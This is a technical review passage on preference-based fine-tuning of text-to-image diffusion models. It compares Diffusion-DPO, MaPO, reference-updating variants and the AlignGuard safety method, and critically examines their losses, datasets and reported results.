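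| SDXL | ToPO | 0.744 | 0.647 | 0.934 | 1.032 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, supervised fine-tuning beat Diffusion-DPO by a wide margin in all three papers. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO beat supervised fine-tuning, which made the model worse in two of the three. All three papers tested the Diffusion-DPO models released by the method's developers, so their results are repeated measurements of the same models rather than of independent training runs.

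The source of the training images probably explains the reversal. According to Li and colleagues in the DMPO paper, the images in Pick-a-Pic came from an early version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, an improved version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even an average image from this set is a good example for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate, but SDXL gains little from copying the images and can learn more from the comparisons. This also casts doubt on the large gains from Diffusion-SDPO on the older model. The method cuts the rejected image's gradient to a fraction, which brings it closer to supervised fine-tuning, already the better method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On SDXL, the same change added only 0.017.

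## MaPO: preference training without a reference model

Diffusion-DPO and most of its revisions measure the trained model against a reference model. In *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024) argue that this comparison hinders training when the preference data look very different from what the model already produces, a problem they call reference mismatch. Their method, MaPO, trains on preference pairs without a reference model. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) published a heavily revised version under the same title at AAAI, a large AI conference. The loss, datasets and numbers changed, so the two versions need to be considered separately.

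### Reference mismatch

The 2024 version starts from what the Diffusion-DPO loss rewards. The loss on a pair falls below its starting value when the trained model favours the chosen image by more than the reference model does:

$$\log p_\theta(x^w \mid c) - \log p_\theta(x^l \mid c) \;>\; \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w \mid c) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l \mid c)$$

A user simply wants the left side to be above zero, so that the chosen image is more likely than the rejected one. One condition can hold without the other when the right side is far from zero, whether positive or negative.

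*Reference-chosen mismatch* occurs when the chosen images are far from what the reference model makes, such as cartoons for a model that normally produces photographic images. Suppose the reference model's log-likelihood is −140 for the chosen image and −100 for the rejected one, a gap of −40. If the trained model's values are −130 and −105, the gap is −25. Diffusion-DPO counts this as a gain of 15 and reduces the gradient on the pair, although the trained model still gives the rejected image a much higher likelihood. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect in language models. When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, DPO can weaken the training signal before the trained model has corrected the ranking.

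In *reference-rejected mismatch*, the rejected images are the distant ones, such as nude images for a prompt that normally gives clothed figures, so the model gives the chosen image a higher likelihood even before training. Hong and colleagues argue that Diffusion-DPO adds little in this case, and that the model never properly learns what to reject. This argument is weaker, because the Diffusion-DPO loss starts at $\log 2$ on every pair, whatever the reference model's preference, and the gradient is therefore as strong here as in other cases. If anything, a method that only compares the likelihoods of the two images has less left to correct.

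The 2026 version drops the two forms and defines mismatch as the divergence between the preference data and the initial reference model. Hong and colleagues also explain the harm differently, arguing that DPO assumes both images in a pair come from the ideal model that training is meant to produce, whereas most real pairs come from other generators.

The MaPO paper measures mismatch by generating images with the initial model and using DINOv2 to compare them with the dataset's images for the same prompts. Low similarity counts as high mismatch. From least to most mismatch, the five tasks were general preference, cultural representation, safe generation, style learning and personalisation. This is a rough measure, because it compares individual images rather than distributions. Two pictures from the same varied model can look unlike each other, so a task with open-ended prompts could appear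 mismatched even if the model and the data agreed perfectly. The measure also doesn't show whether the chosen or the rejected images cause the mismatch.

Lowering β weakens the penalty for departing from the reference, but this doesn't seem to be enough. In the 2024 version, Hong and colleagues trained Diffusion-DPO on cartoon pairs with β values from 2,500 down to 50. Even at 50, the model didn't produce cartoons when the prompt contained photographic terms such as a camera model. In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) cut β from 5,000 to 1,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ordinary Pick-a-Pic pairs, and PickScore fell from 21.36 to 21.26. *PC-Diffusion* (2025) also criticises DPO for its sensitivity to the choice of reference. It leaves the image model unchanged and instead trains a small preference classifier to steer generation.

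### The MaPO loss

Write $e^w$ and $e^l$ for the trained model's noise-prediction errors on the chosen and rejected images. The 2026 loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{MaPO}} = e^w + \frac{1}{\beta}\,L_{\text{margin}}, \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(\phi_\beta(e^w) - \phi_\beta(e^l)\big)$$

$$\phi_\beta(e) = \left(\frac{e}{\exp(e) - 1}\right)^{\beta}$$

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen image. The second, the margin loss, is the Bradley-Terry model with a new score. The link function $\phi_\beta$ turns an error into a score between 0 and 1, with lower errors giving higher scores. The margin loss falls as the chosen image's score rises above the rejected one's.

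If the error is 0.10 on the chosen image and 0.20 on the rejected one, and β is 1, the scores are 0.951 and 0.903. The difference of 0.048 gives a margin loss of $-\log\sigma(0.048) \approx 0.670$, compared with 0.693 if the errors were equal. Adding the supervised term gives a total loss of 0.770.

Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, their difference can never reach 1, and the margin loss can't fall below $-\log\sigma(1) \approx 0.313$. The Diffusion-DPO loss has no such lower bound and can get as close to zero as the gap between the errors allows. When β is 1, MaPO's margin loss stays well above 0.313. A network that always predicted zero noise would have an error of about 1, which still scores 0.58, so ruining the model's predictions on rejected images reduces the loss only slightly.

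With the errors above, each MaPO gradient update pulls the model towards the chosen image with a weight of 1.24, of which 1 comes from the supervised term and 0.24 from the margin. It pushes the model away from the rejected image with a weight of 0.23. In Diffusion-DPO, the two weights are equal.

The smaller push matters when the model gets worse at both images. In the earlier worked example, the Diffusion-DPO loss fell although the error rose by 0.0002 on the chosen image and by 0.0004 on the rejected one. With the same changes, the MaPO loss at β = 1 rises by about 0.00015. The MaPO loss can still fall when both errors rise, but only if the rejected image's error rises more than about five times as fast as the chosen one's.

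### What β does

MaPO has no reference model, so β no longer controls the distance from one. Raising the score to the power β multiplies its gradient by β, which the factor 1/β cancels. This leaves the score raised to the power β − 1, which shrinks as β grows because scores are below 1. The table gives the strength of the margin term's pull and push for errors of 0.10 and 0.20. The supervised term always has a weight of 1.

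| β | Score of chosen image | Score of rejected image | Added pull towards chosen image | Push away from rejected image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.604 | 0.362 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 128 | 0.0016 | 0.000002 | 0.0004 | 0.0000006 |

At β = 128, MaPO is practically supervised fine-tuning for errors of this size. The margin term still has an effect when errors are much smaller, such as 0.01 and 0.02, where the added pull is about 0.12. Such low errors are most likely on the noisiest steps, where the noise is easiest to predict, so a large β probably limits the use of rejected images to the steps that determine the overall structure.

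In the 2026 personalisation task, Hong and colleagues compared β values of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. They recommend a larger β when mismatch is severe because it emphasises matching the target images, and they note that DreamBooth also relies mainly on a supervised loss. This emphasis makes it harder to attribute MaPO's results on the most mismatched tasks to preference training.

The 2024 loss multiplies the margin term by β instead of dividing by it, so a larger β strengthens the margin in this version but weakens it in the 2026 one. It also has no power in the link function, and it multiplies the difference between the scores by $T = 1000$ before applying σ. With errors of 0.10 and 0.20, the quantity inside σ is about 48, so the margin loss is almost zero and only supervised fine-tuning remains. If the errors are swapped, the push away from the rejected image has a weight of about 24 at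 the published setting of β = 0.05. The margin term therefore acts almost only on pairs that the model orders wrongly. The floor of 0.313 applies only to the 2026 formula.

### What is lost without a reference

Hong and colleagues justify the new score by pointing out that the Bradley-Terry model works with any score that orders the outputs correctly, and DPO's log-ratio is one of many. They require the score to rise with image quality, stay within bounds and preserve the order of preferences, and they argue that $\phi_\beta$ does all three.

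The first of these is doubtful because some images are harder to denoise than others, whatever their quality. For example, a detailed market scene will usually have a higher error than a blurry picture of an empty sky. Diffusion-DPO removes most of this difference by subtracting the reference model's errors, so neither image in a pair starts with an advantage. MaPO compares the raw errors. If people chose the market scene over the sky, the margin term would treat the pair as wrongly ordered even if the model drew market scenes well. The 2026 loss limits the damage by keeping the effect of such a pair small, whereas under the 2024 loss the effect could be large.

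### Turning a target image into a pair

MaPO can also train on data that contain no comparisons. For each prompt and target image, Hong and colleagues treat the target as the chosen image and the model's own output for that prompt as the rejected one. This turns a folder of cartoons or a few photographs of a dog into preference pairs without human judgements.

The recipe assumes that the model's output is worse than the target. That assumption is safe when the target is a particular dog the model has never seen, but less safe for general quality. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) build pairs in a similar way in *SePPO*, taking rejected images from earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model), but warn that these images are not always worse. They therefore compare the current model's error on the target image with the earlier checkpoint's. If the current model's error is lower, the generated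 image counts as rejected. If it is higher, the checkpoint may well have produced a good image, so the loss changes sign and the model learns from both images.

### The Pick datasets

For the other tasks, Hong and colleagues built their own datasets. In both versions, they took prompts from the second version of Pick-a-Pic and used the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to reduce each one to a plain description of the scene, but the later steps differed.

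| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Pick-Style (cartoon and pixel art), Pick-Safety | Pick-Cartoon, Pick-Safety, Pick-Culture |
| Starting prompts | 1,000 for each dataset | 20,000 |
| Source of the images | SDXL, the model being trained | FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1 |
| Selection | Extra words in the prompt determine which image is chosen | Model judges score the images out of 10, and those above 5 stay in |
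| Scoring of the results | GPT-4o chooses between two images | Qwen2-VL-7B and GPT-4o give scores out of 10 |

In the 2024 cartoon set, the chosen images came from prompts that began with a request for Disney-style animation, and the rejected images came from prompts for a realistic image. In Pick-Safety, the prompts all mentioned women or girls. The chosen images came from the plain description, and the rejected images came from the same description with an added request for sexual content. During training, the model received only the plain description. SDXL had generated every chosen image itself, so it could already make cartoons when asked, and the training aimed to make it do so by default.

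In the 2026 version, the images come from FLUX.1, a newer and much larger model, so a model trained on them may pick up its general look along with the cartoon style or the safer content. Two different datasets are called Pick-Safety, and results on one don't carry over to the other.

### General preference results

General preference has the least mismatch of the tasks, so by Hong and colleagues' account MaPO should have little advantage there. The 2026 version of their paper compares SDXL models trained on Pick-a-Pic. InPO and SmPO are later variants of Diffusion-DPO that estimate the noise behind each training image instead of drawing it at random.

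| Model | PickScore | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaPO | 22.9 | 31.2 | 6.34 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.9 | 31.1 | 6.03 |
| SmPO | 23.0 | 30.8 | 6.18 |
| InPO | 22.5 | 30.2 | 6.14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.0 | 29.6 | 5.95 |
| SDXL before training | 22.4 | 30.0 | 6.03 |

MaPO and Diffusion-DPO tie on PickScore and are almost level on HPS. MaPO is clearly ahead on the Aesthetics score, 6.34 against 6.03, but that score does not depend on the prompt. In the 2024 version, MaPO had an Aesthetics score of 6.17 and was behind Diffusion-DPO on PickScore, at 22.5 against 22.7.

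Other researchers' tests of the released MaPO model are less favourable. In an earlier version of their paper, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) reported a PickScore of 22.34 for it on Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 22.27 for SDXL without preference training and 22.72 for Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-DPO also led on HPS, CLIP similarity and ImageReward, while MaPO led on Aesthetics with 6.18. Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same order, with PickScores of 21.945 for MaPO and 22.264 for Diffusion-DPO. The Aesthetics score of 6.18 is close to the score reported for MaPO in 2024 and well below the one reported in 2026, so the released model is probably the older version. These tests therefore neither confirm nor contradict the 2026 table.

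In 2024, Hong and colleagues entered their MaPO model anonymously in Imgsys, a public site where visitors choose the better of two images. After about 4,000 votes it ranked 7th of 25 models, while SDXL ranked 18th and Diffusion-DPO 20th. This is the best evidence for MaPO on general preference, since the voters had no connection with the training data or the automatic scores. They may just have liked more attractive images, which would fit the Aesthetics result. The votes also give reason to doubt the automatic scores, because Diffusion-DPO beats SDXL on most of them but ranked slightly below it here.

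### Costs

MaPO has no reference model, so each pair needs two passes through the network instead of four. On four A100 processors with equal batch sizes, MaPO took 14.5% less time than Diffusion-DPO to complete one epoch on Pick-a-Pic. Its peak memory use, not counting the model itself, was 17.5% lower. The time saving is well below half because the passes that MaPO removes need no gradients and are therefore faster than the others. MaPO could fit 16 pairs at once on each processor, compared with 4 for Diffusion-DPO.

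These figures are for full fine-tuning. The memory saving should be smaller with LoRA, because it leaves the original weights unchanged, and switching off the added weights gives the reference model without storing a second copy.

### Whether the gain grows with mismatch

Hong and colleagues' central claim in the 2026 version is that MaPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO increases with mismatch. They support it with three tasks, in which they trained models with both methods on increasing amounts of the same data. In cultural representation, which has the least mismatch, Diffusion-DPO performed roughly as well as MaPO. The gap was wider in safe generation and widest in style learning.

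Three tasks are weak evidence for a trend. If mismatch had no effect and every order were equally likely, the gaps would still fall in this order one time in six. The tasks also differ in many ways besides mismatch. A cartoon style changes the whole picture, whereas a safety problem may involve only a small part of it. One point on a ten-point safety scale also isn't equivalent to one point on a style scale.

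The other two tasks add little evidence. General preference uses different measures, and personalisation, which has the greatest mismatch, has no Diffusion-DPO result to compare with MaPO's. MaPO's nearest rival in personalisation was Direct Consistency Optimization, a specialised method that does use a reference model. It came close to MaPO on image similarity, even though a reference should do the most harm in this task.

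The scoring is also a problem, because the same kind of model judge, with the same ten-point template, both filtered the training images and graded the trained models. If a judge gives high marks for "cartoon" to any picture with thick outlines and bright colours, the filter keeps such pictures, the model learns to make them, and the judge scores them highly, whether or not people would consider them better cartoons. Every method trained on the same filtered images, so the overlap doesn't automatically favour MaPO. It does favour whichever method moves furthest towards those images, and MaPO's design allows it to move further from the starting model. Using two judges helps only if they don't share the same biases. Human ratings, or a judge not used in the filtering, would settle the question.

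The 2024 experiments avoid this circularity because the wording of the prompts determined the pairs, and GPT-4o only judged the results. MaPO won at least 73% of GPT-4o's comparisons with Diffusion-DPO on the style and safety sets. The two methods had similar automatic scores on general preference, which fits the claim that MaPO helps more when the mismatch is strong. The Imgsys votes fit this claim less well, since MaPO ranked far above Diffusion-DPO there despite the mild mismatch. The 2024 experiments also used a different loss and only 1,000 pairs per set. Together, the two versions make it likely that MaPO adapts faster than Diffusion-DPO to small sets of unfamiliar images, but they don't establish that the gain rises steadily with the mismatch.

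### Updating the reference instead

If a fixed reference is the problem, it can be updated during training instead of removed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts these two approaches in language models and cites evidence that a model without the reference constraint is prone to severe degeneration. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced two ways to update the reference. A soft update gradually blends the trained model into the reference, while a hard update replaces the reference with a copy of the trained model after a fixed number of steps.

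Both have reached image and video generation. Linear-DPO, from Li and colleagues, uses a soft update after every training step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta$$

When γ is close to 1, the reference lags behind the trained model. *RealDPO* (2025) also adds a reference update to the Diffusion-DPO loss. Zhang and colleagues compared three choices of reference on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the reference was the initial model, scores rose and then fell as the trained model overfitted. Using the latest checkpoint made training unstable, while choosing at random from all past checkpoints made it steadier.

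Kang and colleagues explain why updating the reference model is riskier for diffusion models than for language models. When the trained model becomes the new reference, the gap between the two returns to zero, and the loss again rewards widening it. In language models this reset restrains the implicit reward, but in their diffusion experiments the model kept increasing its prediction errors, which reopened the gap. With a hard update every 32 steps, its images broke down. They therefore limit how far the reference can move. At intervals they compare the errors of the current reference and the original model on a few chosen images, and they freeze the reference once the difference passes a threshold. They also give more weight to early denoising steps, where the preference signal was weakest.

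On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the reference updates alone raised PickScore from 21.36 to 21.88 and ImageReward from 0.32 to 0.58. Adding extra weight on early steps raised them further, to 21.93 and 0.65. In the 2025 version, Kang and colleagues also measured how often the trained model's implicit reward was higher for the image that people had chosen. It was higher in 48% of validation pairs for the released Diffusion-DPO model, no better than chance, and in 60% for their own model. These results support Hong and colleagues' view that a fixed reference limits learning, but they also show that a model can avoid this limit by updating the reference instead of removing it.

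The only direct comparison favours the updated reference. On SDXL, images from Kang and colleagues' model beat those from the released MaPO model on 81% of prompts by PickScore, 75% by HPS and 66% by ImageReward, and lost only on Aesthetics, with 45%. But both models had trained on Pick-a-Pic, where mismatch is mildest and MaPO helps least. Kang and colleagues did not train on cartoons, safety pairs or a single subject, where a reference that can move only a limited distance might still restrict the model.

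## Safe generation across many harms: Pick-Safety and AlignGuard

Preference training can make an image model safer if each pair contains a safe image marked as chosen and an unsafe one marked as rejected. The 2024 version of Pick-Safety, one of the MaPO datasets, covers only sexual content. AlignGuard, a method based on Diffusion-DPO, extends this approach to hundreds of harmful concepts.

### Pick-Safety

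In the 2024 experiment, Hong and colleagues trained three copies of SDXL on 1,000 Pick-Safety pairs, one with MaPO, one with Diffusion-DPO and one with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen images. They generated images for prompts from I2P, a collection of human-written prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o judged the MaPO image safer than the Diffusion-DPO image 87% of the time and safer than the supervised fine-tuning image 92% of the time. For one prompt that asked for a naked woman, the MaPO model drew her fully dressed, while the other models, including SDXL without safety training, produced unsafe images.

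These win rates compare one model with another, so they don't show how safe the MaPO model is. A model that produces unsafe images for 30% of prompts would usually beat one that produces them for 60%. Hong and colleagues say that the MaPO model can't guarantee perfect screening. I2P also covers harms that the training pairs did not include, such as violence and self-harm, and a single win rate doesn't show whether the training helped with those.

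MaPO's large win over supervised fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with Hong and colleagues' description of Pick-Safety as a case where the model favours the chosen images from the start. On pairs that the model already orders correctly by a clear margin, the 2024 version of MaPO is little more than supervised fine-tuning. If most pairs had been like this, the two methods would have produced similar models. For many pairs, the initial model probably favoured the chosen image only slightly, or favoured the rejected one.

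The 2026 experiment used the newer Pick-Safety and tested the models on ordinary prompts from the Human Preference Dataset. Hong and colleagues found that MaPO's safety score kept rising as the training set grew, while the score for supervised fine-tuning gradually fell. The judges that scored safety had also filtered the training images, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

One test prompt was for an oil painting of women in the style of Samokhvalov, a Soviet painter, and contained no sexual words. SDXL still produced an unsafe image, so filtering prompts isn't enough. Diffusion-DPO improved the image only slightly, while MaPO produced a fully clothed figure. Nudes are a normal subject of oil painting, though, so some users would consider the clothed version a failure, which a safety score doesn't capture.

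Hong and colleagues warn that their method could also make it easier and cheaper to train a model to produce unsafe images.

### Why safe images alone are not enough

Supervised fine-tuning never uses the rejected images, which in Pick-Safety contain all the unsafe content. Two models with equal errors on the safe images therefore have the same loss, even if one also generates nude images for harmless prompts.

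This kind of training may even make unsafe images more likely. A safe and an unsafe picture for the same prompt often share a pose, background and lighting, so learning to denoise one also helps the model denoise the other. Diffusion-SDPO has to correct for the same overlap. The overlap explains why supervised fine-tuning failed to improve safety, but it is a weaker explanation for the decline that Hong and colleagues observed.

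The outcome also depends on the training prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on unsafe prompts paired with safe images does teach the model to ignore the harmful part of a request. AlignGuard's data contain such examples, but Pick-Safety's do not, because its training prompts are plain descriptions of the scene.

### AlignGuard's matched prompts

In *AlignGuard*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used Diffusion-DPO to suppress 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They first called the method SafetyDPO, and the programme of ICCV, a computer vision conference, still listed it under that name in October 2025.

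AlignGuard's dataset, CoProV2, starts from keywords such as "blood" or "bully". A language model wrote short image captions around each keyword, then rewrote every caption to remove the harm. A caption about people fighting in a street, with blood everywhere, might become one about people dancing there. The image model due for safety training then generated a picture from each caption. This produced 23,690 matched pairs, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

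The process needs no human labels because it always treats the image from the rewritten caption as the better one. However, the two images may differ in mood and setting as well as in harm, because the rewriting instructions specify a very positive sentence, which can state the opposite of the original.

Many of the rejected images may also be harmless. Before training, automatic detectors flagged only 51% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced from the unsafe test prompts. If the rate is similar for the training prompts, about half of the pairs train the model against an image that the detectors would not have flagged.

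### Two preference terms

Each pair of images appears in the loss twice, once with each prompt. Let $c^U$ and $c^S$ be the unsafe and safe prompts, $x^U$ and $x^S$ the images made from them, and $L_{\text{D}}(x^w, x^l; c)$ the Diffusion-DPO loss for a chosen image, a rejected image and a prompt. AlignGuard minimises

$$L_{\text{D}}(x^S, x^U;\, c^U) \;+\; L_{\text{D}}(x^S, x^U;\, c^S)$$

The first term trains the model to prefer the safe image when the prompt asks for the unsafe one. This protects against harmful requests, but it also rewards the model for ignoring part of a prompt, which it could start doing with harmless prompts too. The second term reduces this risk by using the safe prompt, for which the preferred image is the one the user asked for, so the model is also trained to follow instructions.

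When Liu and colleagues left out the second term, the inappropriate probability on their test set, which is the share of generated images that the detectors flag as unsafe, rose from 0.07 to 0.16. Image quality also got worse, with FID rising from 70.96 to 74.82 and the CLIP score falling from 32.32 to 30.78. The accompanying text describes the change as a lower FID and a higher CLIP score, which would be an improvement, but the figures support the paper's conclusion that the term helps. The term is meant to protect normal behaviour, but it also improves safety because it pushes the model away from the unsafe image, which reinforces the first term.

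No loss can make a model safer without changing its outputs. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, express this through total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of images. If $A$ is the set of unsafe images, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_\theta, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\ge\; \lvert\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(A) - p_\theta(A)\,\rvert$$

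AlignGuard reduced the share of images flagged from 0.51 to 0.07, so its total variation distance from the original model must average at least 0.44 over these prompts. A safety method can at best confine this change to unsafe prompts, which is the purpose of the second term.

A single preference label used for safety also cannot record a separate judgement of quality. *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) separates the two by training on the images people prefer while minimising a safety cost.

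### Experts and merging

Whether an object such as a knife is harmful often depends on whether it appears in, say, a kitchen or a scene of harassment. Liu and colleagues found that performance fell as they trained one model on more concepts, and they suspected that the variety of scenes made the harmful features hard to identify. So they trained a separate LoRA, which they call a safety expert, for each of the seven categories. Each expert took about two hours to train on one GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 18 hours for SDXL.

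Running seven experts together causes interference, and running them separately multiplies the cost of every image. Their algorithm, Co-Merge, combines the experts into one LoRA of the original size:

1. Take 100 unsafe prompts, spread evenly over the categories, and run each prompt through the image model once with each expert.
2. For each prompt and each neuron position in the LoRA, record which expert has the largest activation there, ignoring the sign.
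3. At each position, copy the neuron from the expert that had the largest activation most often.

The table shows an invented example with three experts, three neurons and ten prompts. Each cell lists the values for the violence, sexual-content and hate experts, in that order.

| Neuron | Activations on the first prompt | Largest on the first prompt | Times largest over ten prompts | Copied from |
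|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.2, −0.4 | Violence | 6, 1, 3 | Violence |
| 2 | 0.1, −0.8, 0.3 | Sexual content | 2, 7, 1 | Sexual content |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 | Hate | 5, 1, 4 | Violence |

The hate expert contributes nothing to the merged LoRA, although it had the largest activation for neuron 3 on four of the ten prompts. Co-Merge uses only the number of prompts on which each expert has the largest activation, so the size of the margin has no effect.

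On the CoProV2 test set, the merged LoRA had an inappropriate probability of 0.07 and beat every individual expert in every category. A single LoRA trained on all the data did much worse. Liu and colleagues report its average as 0.16, but its scores in the seven categories average about 0.20.

Co-Merge is based on the idea that different neurons handle different harms, but the individual experts' results only weakly support it. The matching expert did best only in the hate and violence categories. The hate expert did better than the sexual-content expert on sexual prompts (0.11 against 0.16), and the self-harm expert tied for the worst score on self-harm. Liu and colleagues attribute this to visual features shared across categories, such as blood in scenes of both violence and self-harm.

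If the experts overlap this much, some of the gain from merging may come from altering the model more than each expert does, because choosing the largest activations tends to select the strongest changes that any expert learned. The rank test shows that a larger LoRA can produce a similar gain. Raising the rank from 4 to 8 cut the inappropriate probability from 0.07 to 0.03, but it also raised the FID to 73.42 and slightly lowered the CLIP score to 31.91.

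Merging the same experts with Model Soups, which averages their weights, left image quality almost unchanged, with an FID of 69.83 and a CLIP score of 33.40, but reduced the inappropriate probability only to 0.14. TIES, which resolves conflicts between the experts' changes, reached 0.09 but lowered the CLIP score to 28.85. Co-Merge is clearly better than TIES on quality and clearly better than Model Soups on safety. It also works with very few prompts. With ten instead of 100, the inappropriate probability was 0.08 and the CLIP score rose to 33.35.

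### The preferred image for an unsafe prompt

A language model can answer a harmful request with a written refusal. Image models have no obvious equivalent, so Liu and colleagues tried two visual refusals as the chosen image in each pair. One was a completely black picture, and the other was the unsafe image with a warning sign over it.

| Chosen image | Inappropriate probability | FID | CLIP score |
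|---|---|---|---|
| Matched safe image | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |
| Warning sign | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |

The matched image was clearly the safest choice. Diffusion-DPO learns from the difference between two images, and in a matched pair much of that difference is in the harmful part. A black image differs from the rejected one everywhere, so the model can't learn from it what was wrong, and the high FID suggests that training on black images also damaged ordinary pictures. An image with a warning sign still contains whatever unsafe content the sign doesn't cover. It did slightly better than the matched image on both quality measures, though, so the matched image's only advantage over it is safety.

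A matched image also has a practical drawback because the user receives a different picture from the one they requested, with no sign that the model has ignored part of the prompt.

### Comparison with SLD, ESD-u and UCE

Liu and colleagues compared AlignGuard with three methods designed to suppress unwanted content. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) needs no training and steers each denoising step away from a written description of the unwanted content. ESD-u, a version of Erased Stable Diffusion for broad concepts, fine-tunes the network so that its predictions for a concept move away from that concept. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) directly rewrites the cross-attention weights that connect words to images.

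The table gives the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. I2P and Unsafe Diffusion contain human-written prompts that AlignGuard was not trained on. The quality scores come from 3,000 harmless captions in COCO, a standard set of photographs with descriptions.

| Method | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
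| UCE | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| ESD-u | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| SLD | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| AlignGuard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

AlignGuard had the lowest inappropriate probability on all three sets and stayed closest to the original model on both quality measures. Its lead is largest on its own test set, where the prompts come from the same language model and the same 723 concepts as the training data. On Unsafe Diffusion, it leads ESD-u by only 0.05. On 8,000 prompts that Liu and colleagues wrote around 200 new concepts, the inappropriate probability fell from 0.41 to 0.06. The training therefore generalises to new concepts, though perhaps less well to prompts in a different style. AlignGuard also produced fewer unsafe images than ESD-u in tests with adversarial prompts.

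The safety gains carried over to larger models. On CoProV2, the inappropriate probability fell from 0.51 to 0.12 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.49 to 0.09 for SDXL. FID worsened more for SDXL, rising from 68.90 to 75.20. Its images also became slightly less varied, whereas variety did not change for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Liu and colleagues gave the three rival methods only the names of the seven categories, whereas AlignGuard had thousands of prompts and images. They say they did this because the rival methods collapsed when set to remove all 723 concepts, and their supplementary results confirm this for two of the three.

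| Method with all 723 concepts | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD-u | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
| UCE | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 245.36 | 3.06 |

ESD-u and UCE lost much of their ability to draw what a prompt describes. SLD hardly changed, so AlignGuard's lead over it does not depend on the length of the concept list. Guidance methods like SLD average several categories of harm into one region to avoid, which may explain why a hundred times as many concepts made so little difference to it. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the conflicts between categories that this averaging ignores.

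The comparison tests ESD-u and UCE at two extremes, with seven names and with 723 concepts. Liu and colleagues say that existing methods begin to degrade above about 100 concepts. A list just below that limit would have been a stronger test, because it would have given both methods more detail than the seven names without degrading their performance. The results show that AlignGuard can use a much larger set of concepts than ESD-u or UCE, but not how much better it is than these methods at their best.

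Newer versions of the rival approaches are also stronger. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) added a separate control algorithm to two methods that need no training, SLD and SAFREE. On the older CoPro dataset, this reduced the average inappropriate probability from 0.170 to 0.131 for SLD and from 0.153 to 0.088 for SAFREE. CoPro's prompts are milder than CoProV2's, so these figures aren't comparable with AlignGuard's.

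### A reference model did not prevent safety training

AlignGuard's results complicate the case for MaPO. Hong and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO barely improved safety, and they attributed this to the reference model. AlignGuard also uses Diffusion-DPO with a reference model, yet it removed most of the flagged images. Its default β of 5,000 is twice the value in the 2024 MaPO experiments, so it holds the model more tightly to the reference.

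The training data probably explain much of the difference. AlignGuard trains directly on unsafe requests and used about sixteen times as many pairs as the first Pick-Safety. In the 2024 MaPO experiment, the model was trained on plain descriptions and then tested on explicit requests, which were absent from its training data. MaPO may generalise better from such limited data, which would still be useful. Separating the effect of the loss from that of the data would require training MaPO and Diffusion-DPO on the same CoProV2 pairs.

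Liu and colleagues also didn't compare their method with supervised fine-tuning on unsafe prompts paired with safe images. They varied the chosen image, the second loss term and the merging method, but always kept the preference loss. Their results therefore don't show how much the rejected images contribute when the data already pair unsafe prompts with safe images.

### Inconsistent results

Liu and colleagues retrained AlignGuard on parts of CoProV2 and concluded that more data helps. The figures are less orderly than that.

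| Share of the training data | Inappropriate probability | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 72.87 | 27.30 |
| 25% | 0.16 | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 72.76 | 27.20 |
| 100% | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

Safety got worse as the share of data rose from 10% to 50%, then improved sharply with the full data. The CLIP score barely moved across the first three rows, then jumped by five points. Chance in the test images can't explain this, because with 8,000 prompts and one image each, the standard error of a probability near 0.16 is only about 0.004. Either the results vary a lot between training runs, or the full-data model differed from the others in more than the amount of data. In both cases, small differences elsewhere, such as 0.07 for Co-Merge against 0.09 for TIES, mean little without repeated runs.

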